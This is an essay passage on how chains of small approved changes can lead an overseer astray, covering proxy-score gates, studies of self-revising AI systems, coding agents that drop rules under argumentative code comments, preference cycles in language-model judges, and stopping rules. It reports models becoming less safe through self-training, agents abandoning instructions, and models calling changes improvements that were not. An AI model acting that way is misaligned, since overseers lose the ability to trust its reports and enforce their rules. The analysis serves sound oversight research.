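Even with stable values and no cycles, a chain can go wrong if the overseer judges each step by a proxy. The construction by Moser and colleagues shows how this happens step by step. A program's true score is the number of tasks it gets right if it may run for as long as it needs. Its timed score counts only the correct answers it gives within a time limit. An automatic gate accepts every update that raises the timed score. With six tasks, three updates could go as follows:

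| Program | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | none | tasks 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | task 1 | tasks 2–5 | task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | tasks 1–2 | tasks 3–4 | tasks 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | tasks 1–3 | none | tasks 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow correct answer fast, which adds a point to the timed score. It also replaces another slow correct answer with a wrong one, which lowers the true score by one but doesn't affect the timed score, because slow answers never counted toward it. For any even number of tasks 2*k*, *k* updates raise the timed score from 0 to *k* and lower the true score from 2*k* to *k*.

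The city office could end up worse off in the same way. Suppose it handles six kinds of application and counts how many kinds it decides correctly within a week. At first, it decides all six correctly but takes a month. The adviser proposes a shorter form that speeds up one kind of application but leaves out a question that staff need for another. The office's count rises from zero to one. After two more changes like this, the count is three, but the office gets the other three kinds wrong.

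Nobody in this story tries to deceive the office, and the office measures its chosen score correctly. The proof shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Whether the chain is a loss depends on what the overseer wants. If a decision is useless after a week, the timed score is the right one and all three changes are improvements.

The timed score can't reveal the loss even when compared with the first program's score, so the overseer needs the periodic longer test that Moser and colleagues suggest. In their construction, a time limit a little over twice the original is enough to make the loss obvious, with the four programs scoring 6, 5, 4 and 3. If the overseer runs the longer test only after the third update, undoing the damage also requires a saved copy of the first program.

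In practice, slow answers might take far more than twice the limit, and a longer test catches only losses that show up with more time. Moser and colleagues also leave open how quickly the loss could grow if the source of the proposals adapted to the testing schedule.

### Why no automatic gate is perfect

Moser and colleagues prove that if a fully automatic gate must always reach a verdict, it cannot accept every real improvement and reject everything else for all possible programs.

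Suppose the present program answers a question wrongly. The proof constructs a replacement that runs the gate on its own code and then answers so as to make the gate's verdict false. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement also answers wrongly and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement answers correctly, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can refer to themselves in this way.

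Several obvious repairs fail. The result still applies to a gate that tosses coins if its chance of error must be at most one in three for every update. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome program harder to find, but the program still exists. Asking for only one improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because the list can contain a program of the same kind.

This worst-case result doesn't show that ordinary updates fool ordinary gates, and it rules out only having both guarantees at once. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. A more useful gate accepts only updates that come with a proof of improvement, which it can check mechanically. It misses infinitely many real improvements, but an overseer who fears bad steps more than missed opportunities might accept that.

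Time limits also block the construction. If the gate tests a finite list of proposals for a fixed time each, a program that has to run the whole gate inside itself can't finish within its own test, so the gate can judge the timed score correctly every time. But the chain of three updates happens under these same conditions, so the time limit doesn't prevent the loss of slow answers.

The theorems don't cover a gate that uses human input, because such a gate isn't a purely computable procedure. Human oversight might therefore do better, but the theorems don't guarantee it. For example, a person who looked only at the timed score would approve the same three updates.

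*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a statistical limit on gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe and sometimes make mistakes. If the chance of accepting an unsafe change stays the same at every step, unsafe changes accumulate without end. A gate could prevent this by becoming stricter over time. If its chance of accepting an unsafe change at step *n* were 0.001 divided by *n*², for example, the expected number accepted would stay below 0.002 however long the chain. But the paper's theorem implies that a gate whose errors shrink this fast will also accept a smaller and smaller share of the good changes, until improvement stops. An overseer of a very long chain therefore can't rely on one classifier to keep out all the harm and let improvement continue.

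### AI systems that revise themselves

Researchers have observed some of these failures in AI systems, but none of the experiments involved an adviser proposing changes for an overseer to review. In most of them, a system changed itself and decided whether to keep the change. The experiments are therefore better evidence about automated checks on changes than about advice to people.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) provides the clearest measured case of gradual loss. The paper compared language models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves, and every model became less safe. Tests every ten training steps showed a slow, cumulative decline on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A gate that checked only the abilities the training was meant to improve would have missed the decline.

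In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. In some runs the model was told to make a better version of itself, in some it was told to make itself happier, and in some it was given no goal. Each model did three runs under each of these conditions, 54 in all, and most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

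Whether a run stopped before the limit depended mainly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all 18 of their runs, Grok-4 in six of nine, GPT-5.1 in four, Gemini-3 Pro in two and GPT-4o in one. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and it still didn't stop. Claude Opus discarded about 72 percent of its drafts, while GPT-4o discarded fewer than 4 percent.

To test whether the adopted changes were real improvements, Stroganov sampled changes from the runs that asked for a better version. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions again, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. Gemini was no longer available for this test.

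| Model | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The models had adopted all of these changes as improvements, but the new version did better in only 18 of the 76 comparisons and worse in 16. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge repeatedly picked the shorter, more concrete answers that the earlier prompts produced. Grok-4 once added "health literacy" to a list and described the result as "a genuine step forward". Most of Claude Opus's successes came from its first change, which replaced an empty prompt.

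Weak testing was part of the problem. Stroganov found that in 631 notes justifying their decisions, the models never considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance. An overseer could correct this by repeating each test several times.

The comparison has its own weaknesses, since it relied on an AI judge, only one answer from each side, and small samples. It also compared only neighbouring versions. GPT-4o's changes may have made no difference, or each may have been too small to notice even though together they were large, like the settings on the self-torturer's dial. Comparing the first version with the last would have helped to show which was true.

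Stroganov also looked for changes in values. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards. But 22 of the 54 runs dropped the vocabulary of at least one of four values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty) after an earlier version had included it. One Claude Sonnet run cut its prompt to eight words, which left little room for naming values. The study measured only the content of the prompts, so these omissions need not mean that the models behaved differently.

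### Coding agents that rewrite their values

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, tested the effect of written values more directly. A Claude Opus 5 agent improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Most versions of its instructions included a short statement of values. One favoured openness to change and told the agent to prefer bold transformations, while another favoured conservation. Two more stated other values, one had an irrelevant text of similar length instead, and one had no values.

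Normally the researchers restored the original statement before every session. In a variant with a single programming contest problem, the agent could edit its values and carry the edits forward. Each version had ten runs. The average score fell from about 572,000 to 557,000 for agents that started with openness, and rose from about 512,000 to 537,000 for agents that started with conservation. The gap between the best and worst versions shrank to a third.

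So the revisions helped the agents with the least useful values and hurt those with the most useful ones. A preliminary reading also found that the statements grew to several times their original length and turned from general guidance into notes on one programming problem. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the revised values would work on other tasks.

The city office faces a similar risk. If officials rewrote their principles after every change to the housing procedure, the principles might come to describe the procedure instead of providing a standard for judging it. But the experiment was about working habits such as boldness and caution, not moral values, and the agent's safety rules stayed fixed, so it doesn't show that an AI system allowed to revise its ethics would become less ethical.

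### Drift from instructions

An AI system can also depart from its instructions without any change in its values if the instructions conflict with values it acquired in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent had to complete 12 programming tasks in a row while following a rule that favoured one value over another. The pairs of values were usefulness and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security.

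For example, one rule told the agent to export user records under an authorized agreement without removing personal details. In half the conditions, the code also contained comments arguing against the rule, from casual remarks by colleagues to warnings about legal action. The researchers ran every condition ten times with each model and checked after each task whether the agent had broken the rule.

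Agents were generally more likely to abandon a rule that opposed privacy or security than one that supported it. GPT-5 mini broke the rule about exporting personal details nearly every time when the comments were present, and almost never when they were absent. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini's violations rose from zero at the start to 100 percent by the ninth task. Claude Haiku rarely broke rules without pressure, but did in some conditions with it. Grok Code Fast was an exception, because comments about usefulness led it to break a rule that protected privacy.

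An office that tested an adviser's obedience only on the first day could get a misleading result. The office might welcome an adviser that insisted on privacy, but it couldn't count on a commitment that existed only in the adviser's instructions, because anyone able to add text to the documents the adviser reads might weaken that commitment.

The experiment was small and somewhat artificial. Every task forced a choice between two options, all the conflicts involved safety or something close to it, and the researchers did little to establish what caused the drift. Some violations that occurred without pressure may have been simple failures to follow the rule. The agents were writing code, so the study doesn't show how often an adviser would drift in conversation with officials.

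*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more dramatic figures for groups of AI agents that work together for months, but they come from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from running systems. In the simulation, drift lowers the success rate from 87.3 to 50.6 percent, and three countermeasures together remove 81.5 percent of the drift. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are no evidence of how often real agents drift or how well the countermeasures would work.

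### Preference cycles in language models

If an overseer uses a language model to compare proposals, the model's comparisons might form a cycle, such as ranking B above A, C above B, and A above C. Researchers have measured this repeatedly since 2024, and the results vary with the model and the kind of question.

An early study, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024), suggested that the problem might grow as models become more capable, because GPT-4's preferences were less stable than GPT-3.5-turbo's. But the study compared only two models, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model would revise its preferences after examining them, which is different from how often those preferences form cycles.

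Larger studies suggest the opposite. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Random choices would produce a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent.

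Those choices had no consequences for the models, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then carried out the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models again had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). Some models tended to pick whichever option appeared in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for a set of professional tasks, too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues count cycles as incoherent whether or not they come from this position bias. An overseer has reason to separate the two kinds, because it can detect the bias by presenting each pair of options in both orders.

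*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that transitivity rates in economic choices ranged from 95.7 percent for a small Qwen model to 100 percent for a large Llama model and OpenAI's frontier models. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) reports only a few transitivity violations among ten Llama models, all in versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

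Judging long written answers is closer to what an overseer would ask of a model, and the rates of transitivity violations are higher there. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found violations in 4.7 percent of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. These models are no longer the most capable, and newer ones may do better.

Even a low cycle rate can matter if an adviser has many proposals to choose from. Twenty proposals contain 1,140 sets of three, so if 1 percent of those sets formed cycles, there would be about 11 cycles on average. An adviser that searched for proposals the judge would accept could find one of these cycles by accident.

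Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that random departures from a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. Such departures are the usual explanation. If it were right, a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The researchers tested this on seven models with 50 items in each of four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should kill, comparing city populations, and comparing the half-lives of atoms.

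This is a stricter test than looking for cycles. A model that picked A over C only 60 percent of the time would fail it, although its usual choices would still be transitive. But some failures did form a cycle. In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

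Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each internally consistent, and uses one of them for each answer. The combined answers can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example of three groups of voters. Several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one did. But these rankings need not represent different values, since the method also found nearly five in one model's comparisons of city populations, where only one ranking is correct.

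If this explanation is right, a language model that reviews a chain of proposals could behave like the finance official and the service manager, approving one step by one standard and the next by another. Asking the model the same question many times and following the majority wouldn't necessarily help, because majority preferences can form cycles too. The overseer could have the model score each proposal separately several times and rank the proposals by their average scores. That would rule out cycles, but the average would be another proxy and could rise while something it left out got worse.

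## Which rule to adopt, who should hold it, and what it costs

Most safeguards, like averaging a model's scores, stop one kind of failing chain and let another through. An overseer that adopts a rule in advance usually can't know which kind it will face.

### Six rules and three kinds of chain

The city office has experienced all three kinds. The cycle ran from P0 (6,6,6) through P1 (7,7,3) and P2 (8,4,4) to P3 (5,5,5). The chain with changing values went from (6,6,6) to (7,7,5) to (8,8,1), which was a loss under the original weights. In the third chain, the scores rose from (6,6,6) to (8,8,8) while correct decisions became rarer. The table shows where the office would end up under each of six rules.

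| Rule | Cycle | Changing values | Scores that miss something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every step | P0 | (6,6,6) | (6,6,6) |
| Stop after one step | P1 | (7,7,5) | (7,7,7) |
| Compare with the starting point | P1 | (7,7,5) by the original weights, (8,8,1) by the new ones | (8,8,8), unless the office measures something else |
| Remember refused options | P1 | (8,8,1) | (8,8,8) |
| Review after the last step | P0, if the office can go back | (8,8,1), if reviewers use the new weights | (6,6,6), if a fuller test is used and the office can go back |
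| See the whole menu first | P0, if the office chooses by total score | (7,7,5) | (8,8,8) |

Refusing everything avoids every loss in the table, but it rejects (7,7,5), which the office would have been right to accept. It would also reject a policy that was better on every criterion and made more correct decisions.

A limit on the number of steps does well here partly by luck. With a limit of two, the office would end the cycle at P2, which loses to P0 in a direct comparison. The limit also doesn't restrict the size of a step, so the adviser could still take the office from (6,6,6) to (7,7,0) in one step. A limit on the total loss of privacy would prevent that.

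Comparing each proposal with the starting point catches P2 and P3, but the comparison is only as good as the standard it uses. Under the "most criteria" rule, (7,7,0) also beats P0, because it is faster and cheaper.

Groups can benefit from this comparison even when each vote is fair. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, describe a country that votes first on more generous welfare and then on tighter immigration rules to go with it:

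| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | welfare only | no change | both policies |
| 49% | no change | both policies | welfare only |
| 2% | both policies | welfare only | no change |

Welfare wins the first vote with 51 percent. Once it is in place, a different 51 percent adds the immigration rules. Yet 98 percent of voters prefer no change to having both policies. A single vote between the final result and the original state would have shown this.

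The memory rule forbids any option worse than one the chooser has turned down. It blocks nothing in the last two columns, because (8,8,1) is better than both earlier policies by the staff's new weights, and (8,8,8) is better than both by the office's scores.

Seeing the whole menu first works well against changing values because the office chooses before its values change, but the choice has to be final. If the office picks (7,7,5) and reopens the menu some years later, its staff will pick (8,8,1). Seeing the whole menu first makes the problem of misleading scores worse, because the office would immediately pick the policy with the highest scores and the fewest correct decisions.

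Combining rules works better than relying on any single one. The office could write down its original weights, keep a usable copy of its original procedure and allow a fixed number of changes. People who took no part in those changes could then compare the result with the original, using a fuller test than the one that approved each step. This takes more work than checking proposals one at a time, and it protects the office much less if the office can't return to the original procedure.

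### What stopping saves and gives up

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Each step brings a gain of 10, and the harm after *k* steps, judged by the values people held at the start, is *k*². The net result is therefore 10*k* − *k*².

| Steps accepted | Gain | Harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | 400 | −200 |

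It is best to stop after five steps. The fifth step adds 9 to the harm and the sixth adds 11, which is more than the sixth step's benefit. Stopping one step early or late makes little difference, because the net benefit is still 24.

An overseer that used its original values to check only whether each new state was better than the start would miss this stopping point. It would accept nine steps and end with a net gain of 9. To stop at five, it has to measure how much better each state is than the start and notice when that figure begins to fall.

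A judge who measures harm only from the present position never sees a problem, because every step looks like the first one, with a gain of 10, a harm of 1 and a net gain of 9. After 20 steps the recorded net gains total 180, but the result measured by the original values is a loss of 200.

Looking further ahead doesn't help this judge. From any position, taking five more steps appears to be the best plan, with a net gain of 25. A review after five steps would therefore approve another five, and so on up to step 20, much as Gandhi keeps finding five more pills acceptable. Regular reviews protect the overseer only if the reviewers use the original standard.

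An overseer may not know whether a chain is harmful. Suppose a 20-step chain drifts with probability *q*, in which case the harm is *k*² as before, and is otherwise harmless. Accepting every step is then worth 200 − 400*q* on average, and stopping after five is worth 50 − 25*q*, so stopping is better only if *q* is greater than 0.4. Refusing every step is worth 0 and is never the best policy, because stopping after five is worth 25 even if drift is certain.

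The overseer could also choose a different stopping point, or check after five steps whether the chain is drifting and continue only if it isn't. The last column assumes that this check uses no resources and is always right.

| Chance of drift | Accept all 20 | Stop after 5 | Best fixed stopping point | Check after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 160 | 47.5 | 160 (20 steps) | 182.5 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 43.75 | 100 (20 steps) | 156.25 |
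| 0.4 | 40 | 40 | 62.4 (12 steps) | 130 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 50 (10 steps) | 112.5 |
| 1 | −200 | 25 | 25 (5 steps) | 25 |

At a 40 percent chance of drift, accepting every step and stopping after five are equally good, but stopping after 12 is better than either. Checking whether the chain is drifting helps far more than any choice of stopping point, so an overseer with limited resources should probably do that before trying to find the best number of steps.

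These results depend on several assumptions, including that the overseer can't go back. Suppose it learns the truth only after 20 steps but can then return to the fifth state without losing any value. Accepting everything is then worth 200 − 175*q*, which is more than stopping after five steps is worth unless drift is certain. If going back loses 100 in value, stopping after five is better only when the chance of drift exceeds 0.6. The model also leaves out any harm that people suffer before the overseer goes back.

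Changes are often hard to reverse. Rizzo and Whitman note that changing a policy back can be so hard that voters caught in a cycle never return to where they began. When a chain of changes has altered people's values, they may not want to go back even if it would be easy. The ability to reverse the changes then helps only if someone who still applies the original standard has the power to do it.

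Another assumption in the model is that an overseer who plans to stop after five steps will do so. If drift is certain and the overseer instead has a probability *p* of carrying on to the end, starting the chain is worth 25 − 225*p*. This is negative if *p* is greater than one in nine, in which case the overseer should refuse the first step. But if the chance of drift is only one half, the full chain is worth 0 on average, so starting is no worse than refusing, whatever *p* is. Refusing a good first step therefore makes sense only when drift is likely and the chain is hard to stop later.

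Two other assumptions in the model favour accepting steps. The first is that harm starts small and grows gradually, so the first step is always worth taking for an overseer who can stop. It might not be if the first step did most of the damage. The second is that losses are weighted only by their probability. If a loss of 200 would mean the end of the institution, the overseer might reasonably stop earlier than the averages suggest. The model also assumes that the present state won't get worse, which favours refusing steps. If the office's current procedure is getting worse, refusing everything is worth less than 0.

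Finally, the model treats the original values as correct. If people's values improve along the way, some of what the model counts as harm is progress, and a rule that stops the chain after five steps prevents that progress.

### The case against refusing good first steps

Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about whether to reject an acceptable proposal because of what might follow. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) divides the problem into three questions: how good the first decision is, how bad the later one is, and how much more likely the first makes the second. In the illustration with certain drift, the answers are 25, −200 and *p*.

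The third question is the hardest, and Volokh thinks people often answer it with a metaphor when they should describe a mechanism. His main example is the claim that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. Registration might make people see gun ownership as a privilege, or it might give supporters of gun control political momentum. It could discourage some people from buying guns, leaving fewer voters to oppose confiscation. It would also tell the government which houses to search, and it might provide the legal grounds for searching them. Volokh finds only the last two fairly plausible in this case. An overseer can use the same method. The prediction that "more data collection will follow" is a weak reason to refuse a proposal. A stronger reason is that the proposal builds a database that would make the next one easier to carry out, because the overseer can check that.

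Rizzo and Whitman consider three objections to slippery-slope arguments. The simplest is that people can accept the good decision now and refuse the bad one later. They reply that the first decision can change the incentives for making the second. For example, if taxpayers start paying for everyone's healthcare, they have a new reason to regulate smoking and diet. Different people may also make the later decision. The objection is strongest for a single person with good self-control and weakest for an institution whose staff and budget change.

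The second objection is that if a first step leads somewhere bad, anyone who considers the consequences should already find it unattractive. Rizzo and Whitman agree, but say people often overlook distant consequences, and a slippery-slope argument draws attention to them. They add that a decision-maker's interests can differ from society's. A judge may enjoy being merciful in one case, while the resulting weaker rules harm everyone.

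The third objection is that judging a future decision by present values is arbitrary, since people will presumably approve of the decision when they make it. Rizzo and Whitman answer that people don't have to be indifferent about which values they will come to hold, and may have reasons for preferring some futures to others. This supports using the original values in a comparison, but it doesn't show that they should always take priority.

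LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, is more hostile to slippery slope arguments. LaFollette accepts that some are sound. For example, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for two years shouldn't have one drink at an office party, because one drink makes the next more likely. But LaFollette claims that people mainly use such arguments to defend the status quo, and have often used them to defend terrible things. In 1846 an American preacher opposed freeing slaves, arguing that black men might then become governors, legislators and judges. Thomas Taylor mocked women's rights by claiming that they would lead to rights for animals.

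The preacher correctly predicted that Black Americans would become governors and judges, but he was wrong to think this terrible. An overseer can likewise predict accurately where a chain of improvements will lead, judge the result by its current values, and reject a change it ought to welcome. Better forecasting wouldn't correct this mistake.

LaFollette also argues that people fall back on slippery-slope arguments when they lack good evidence. Someone who opposes a speed limit of 90 miles an hour does not need such an argument, because they can cite what happened to road deaths after earlier increases. It is better to use such evidence where it exists, but an AI adviser may propose changes that nobody has tried, and waiting for evidence may mean waiting until the harm has happened. The overseer then has to rely on a description of the mechanism and a rough estimate of its probability.

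Refusing can also become a habit. LaFollette imagines a couple who are told that one dinner without their children will lead them to neglect the family. They have more reason to fear that never going out will teach them to neglect each other. Similarly, an office that rejects every improvement to stay safe may lose the ability to recognize a good one. Some risks are also necessary. As Volokh notes, creating a police force can be a first step towards a police state, but societies still need police.

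Volokh's most useful contribution to the overseer's problem is the idea of a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which a decision that would be good for nearly everyone fails because people reasonably fear what it will lead to. A firm limit on later decisions, such as a commitment to refuse later steps, can remove that fear and make it safe to accept early ones. For example, if a constitution protects the right to own guns, gun owners can accept registration with less worry about confiscation.

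Where no firm limit is available, Volokh suggests presuming against even small changes in sensitive areas unless the benefit is large. This gives up less than refusing every change. In the illustration, it would make sense for an overseer who thought drift was likely and doubted its ability to stop.

### How stopping rules slip

A limit helps only if it lasts. Rizzo and Whitman warn that people who can no longer dispute a decision under a rule may start disputing the rule. Their example is a law that forbids executing murderers with an IQ of 70 or below. The law is clear in individual cases, but someone can always ask why the line is at 70 and not 69. If lawmakers give way, the next person can ask about 68. The adviser could, in good faith, make the same argument about the city office's minimum privacy score of 5.

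Precedent can have the same effect. Suppose officials rate cases from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for granting an exception, and treat two cases as alike if their ratings differ by less than 0.1. They grant an exception at 0.95, then at 0.9 because that case resembles the last one, then at 0.85. They continue in small steps until they reach 0.1, where an exception is plainly wrong. If they had compared every new case with the one at 0.95, they would have refused the exception at 0.85.

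Exceptions also become easier to make as they accumulate. In another of Rizzo and Whitman's examples, judges want to be merciful but also care about their reputation for following precedent. At first only the most compassionate judge makes an exception. Slightly less compassionate judges can then do the same with less harm to their reputations, and eventually most judges depart from the rule, even though most think the system has become too lenient.

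Appealing to a rule's purpose can help if the purpose is clear. If a park bans vehicles to protect pedestrians, nobody needs to debate whether a wheelchair is a vehicle. But a vague purpose, such as protecting works of "serious value", gives people more to argue about than a simple rule does. For the city office, "collect no more than these five items of information" would be easier to defend than "respect applicants' privacy", even though it is more arbitrary.

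A rule that allows rare exceptions may last longer than an absolute one. Rizzo and Whitman suggest turning the IQ limit into a presumption that anyone with an IQ of 70 or below has an intellectual disability. A prosecutor could try to prove otherwise in a particular case, but it wouldn't be enough to say that 70 is hardly different from 71, because that gives no more reason to call the defendant unimpaired than disabled. The city office could likewise presume that any privacy score below 5 is unacceptable and put the burden of proof on the adviser. The adviser might meet that burden with a policy scoring (10,10,4), but not by pointing out that 4.9 is very close to 5. The exceptions must not count as precedents, though, or they will create a new slippery slope.

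The overseer can also make the rule harder to change than an ordinary decision. The United States sets its voting age of 18 in the Constitution, so a simple majority can't move it a month at a time, even though 18 is as arbitrary as many other ages. Similarly, an office could require two-thirds of a separate board to approve any change to its privacy limit. The drawback is that the board can also block a change that nearly everyone rightly wants. And if the limit is worded vaguely, officials can reinterpret it without formally changing it.

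### Who should hold the commitment

If an AI adviser refuses to propose the first step of a chain it expects to go bad, the overseer never learns that the step existed, and nobody can notice if the adviser was wrong. The argument for refusing is that the adviser might foresee a bad chain more clearly than the overseer does. In the illustration, withholding the first step gives up a possible net gain of 25 if the chain drifts, and 200 if it is harmless.

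A silent refusal also takes a decision away from the people who should make it. The city adviser would have to decide how much privacy matters, how likely the officials are to keep their resolutions and whether a later change in their values would be an improvement. The officials might disagree about all of these.

OpenAI takes a similar view in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026, organized around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to a passage of the Spec quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model undermines human agency if it settles for itself what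 a person truly wishes or which future a society ought to have. The model may point out overlooked consequences and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the person's eventual decision as a decision already made.

Relying on the overseer to hold the commitment has problems too. The overseer may not see that separate proposals form a chain, and a persuasive adviser may talk it out of its rule. Teng and colleagues found that a short conversation with a chatbot could shift people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. Asking the overseer to approve more steps can make matters worse. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warned that frequent requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically.

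The adviser can disclose where it expects a chain to lead, while the overseer holds the stopping rule. When the city's adviser proposes P1, it would also report that it expects to propose P2 and then P3, that the office's rule would accept both, and that P3 is worse than P0 on every criterion. It should also say how sure it is, which later steps would be hard to reverse, and which good alternatives it isn't recommending.

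Disclosure is not enough without the stopping rule. In the repeated and upfront money pumps, the office knew the whole series in advance, but its own rule for comparing policies still led it to P3. If it had also resolved to accept nothing with a lower total score than P0, it would have refused P3 in both.

A stopping rule is also less effective without disclosure, because the adviser may have the best information about the chance of drift and the overseer has to set the rule without it. In the illustration, the best number of steps ranges from 5 to 20 depending on that chance.

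The adviser's forecasts could be mistaken or slanted. An adviser that learned which proposals succeed might predict mild endings because officials accept more proposals that way. The overseer can guard against this by recording every forecast and comparing it with what happens. If the adviser predicted at the first step that privacy would fall by one point over the next two changes, and it falls by three, the overseer has a reason to stop the chain there. Volokh defends a similar policy in politics of opposing even minor proposals from groups known to want much broader ones, unless a proposal is clearly very good.

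A forecast will not reveal a loss that neither the adviser nor the overseer measures, so the overseer still needs its own tests. In the chain of three updates from the proof by Moser and colleagues, an adviser that knew only the timed scores would honestly predict steady improvement.

To resist persuasion, the overseer should write the stopping rule before it hears the case for any proposal. The officials who discuss proposals with the adviser every day shouldn't be the only people who can change the rule. If the adviser thinks the limit is a mistake, it should be able to tell the separate board, but it should present the change as a proposal about the limit rather than as one more improvement to the housing procedure.

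The adviser needs some commitments of its own for this to work. It should stop proposing changes at the agreed limit, and it shouldn't split a change the overseer has refused into smaller ones the overseer will accept. According to Mowshowitz, the current Model Spec has a related rule against models getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

The 2025 version described such an arrangement for AI agents that carry out long tasks. The agent and the user agree on a scope, which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must ask for approval. The agent must stay within the scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest, though it can tell the user that a wider scope would give better results. Each scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. A city office could similarly let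 the adviser propose changes for six months, within a fixed limit on privacy, and then require a new agreement.

The decision should stay with the overseer unless the result would be so harmful to other people that an AI system should refuse to help, whatever the overseer wants. For example, if the AI system could see that a chain of improvements ended in a biological weapon, it should refuse to help, not just disclose this and let the overseer choose.

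### Limits in published rules for AI models

Several AI developers have published documents that set such limits. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's "root" rules come first, followed by its other system-level rules, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. The root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as bans on helping to cause catastrophic harm, and neither developers nor users can override them.

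That version of the Spec says a model should not let lower-ranking content change how it interprets a higher-ranking rule, whether the content is a command to ignore the rule, a moral appeal or a logical argument. One of its examples is a user who says that thousands of people will die unless the model complies. The Spec also says models should generally refuse even to debate how the higher-ranking rules apply.

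It also counts a model's own earlier messages as lower-ranking content. In a chain of proposals, a model that treated each of its answers as a precedent for the next could move away from a rule in small steps, as the officials did when they went from 0.95 to 0.1. Going back to the original rule each time is a kind of starting-point comparison.

These provisions protect the AI system's rules from people's arguments, whereas the overseer mostly has to protect its own rule from the AI system's arguments. The ranking can still help. If the city office builds the adviser as a developer, it can put its privacy limit in the developer's instructions, and officials who later use the adviser can't persuade it to drop that limit. But this depends on how well the model follows its instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its models did not yet fully match the Spec, and Saebo and colleagues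 found that coding agents could abandon a rule after reading comments that argued against it.

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models also contains hard constraints, one of which is that Claude should never give significant help to an attack with biological weapons. Most of the document is less rigid, and the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes many parts of it as broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, supported by examples and a ranking of priorities.

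The difference between a hard constraint and a broad principle matters when arguments arrive one after another. Under a principle, the model weighs the considerations in each case, so every new argument can shift the balance a little. A constraint applies whatever the other considerations are, so arguments have less effect, but it also prevents the model from acting on a correct one. That drawback is easiest to accept where mistakes would be catastrophic and legitimate exceptions are very rare. Few of a city office's decisions are like that, so most of its limits should probably be presumptions.

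The published rules can also change step by step. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that publishing rules restrains this, because any change must then be explicit. It applies the same idea within conversations, where users can move a model away from its default of being objective only by an explicit instruction, so that the default doesn't "quietly drift".

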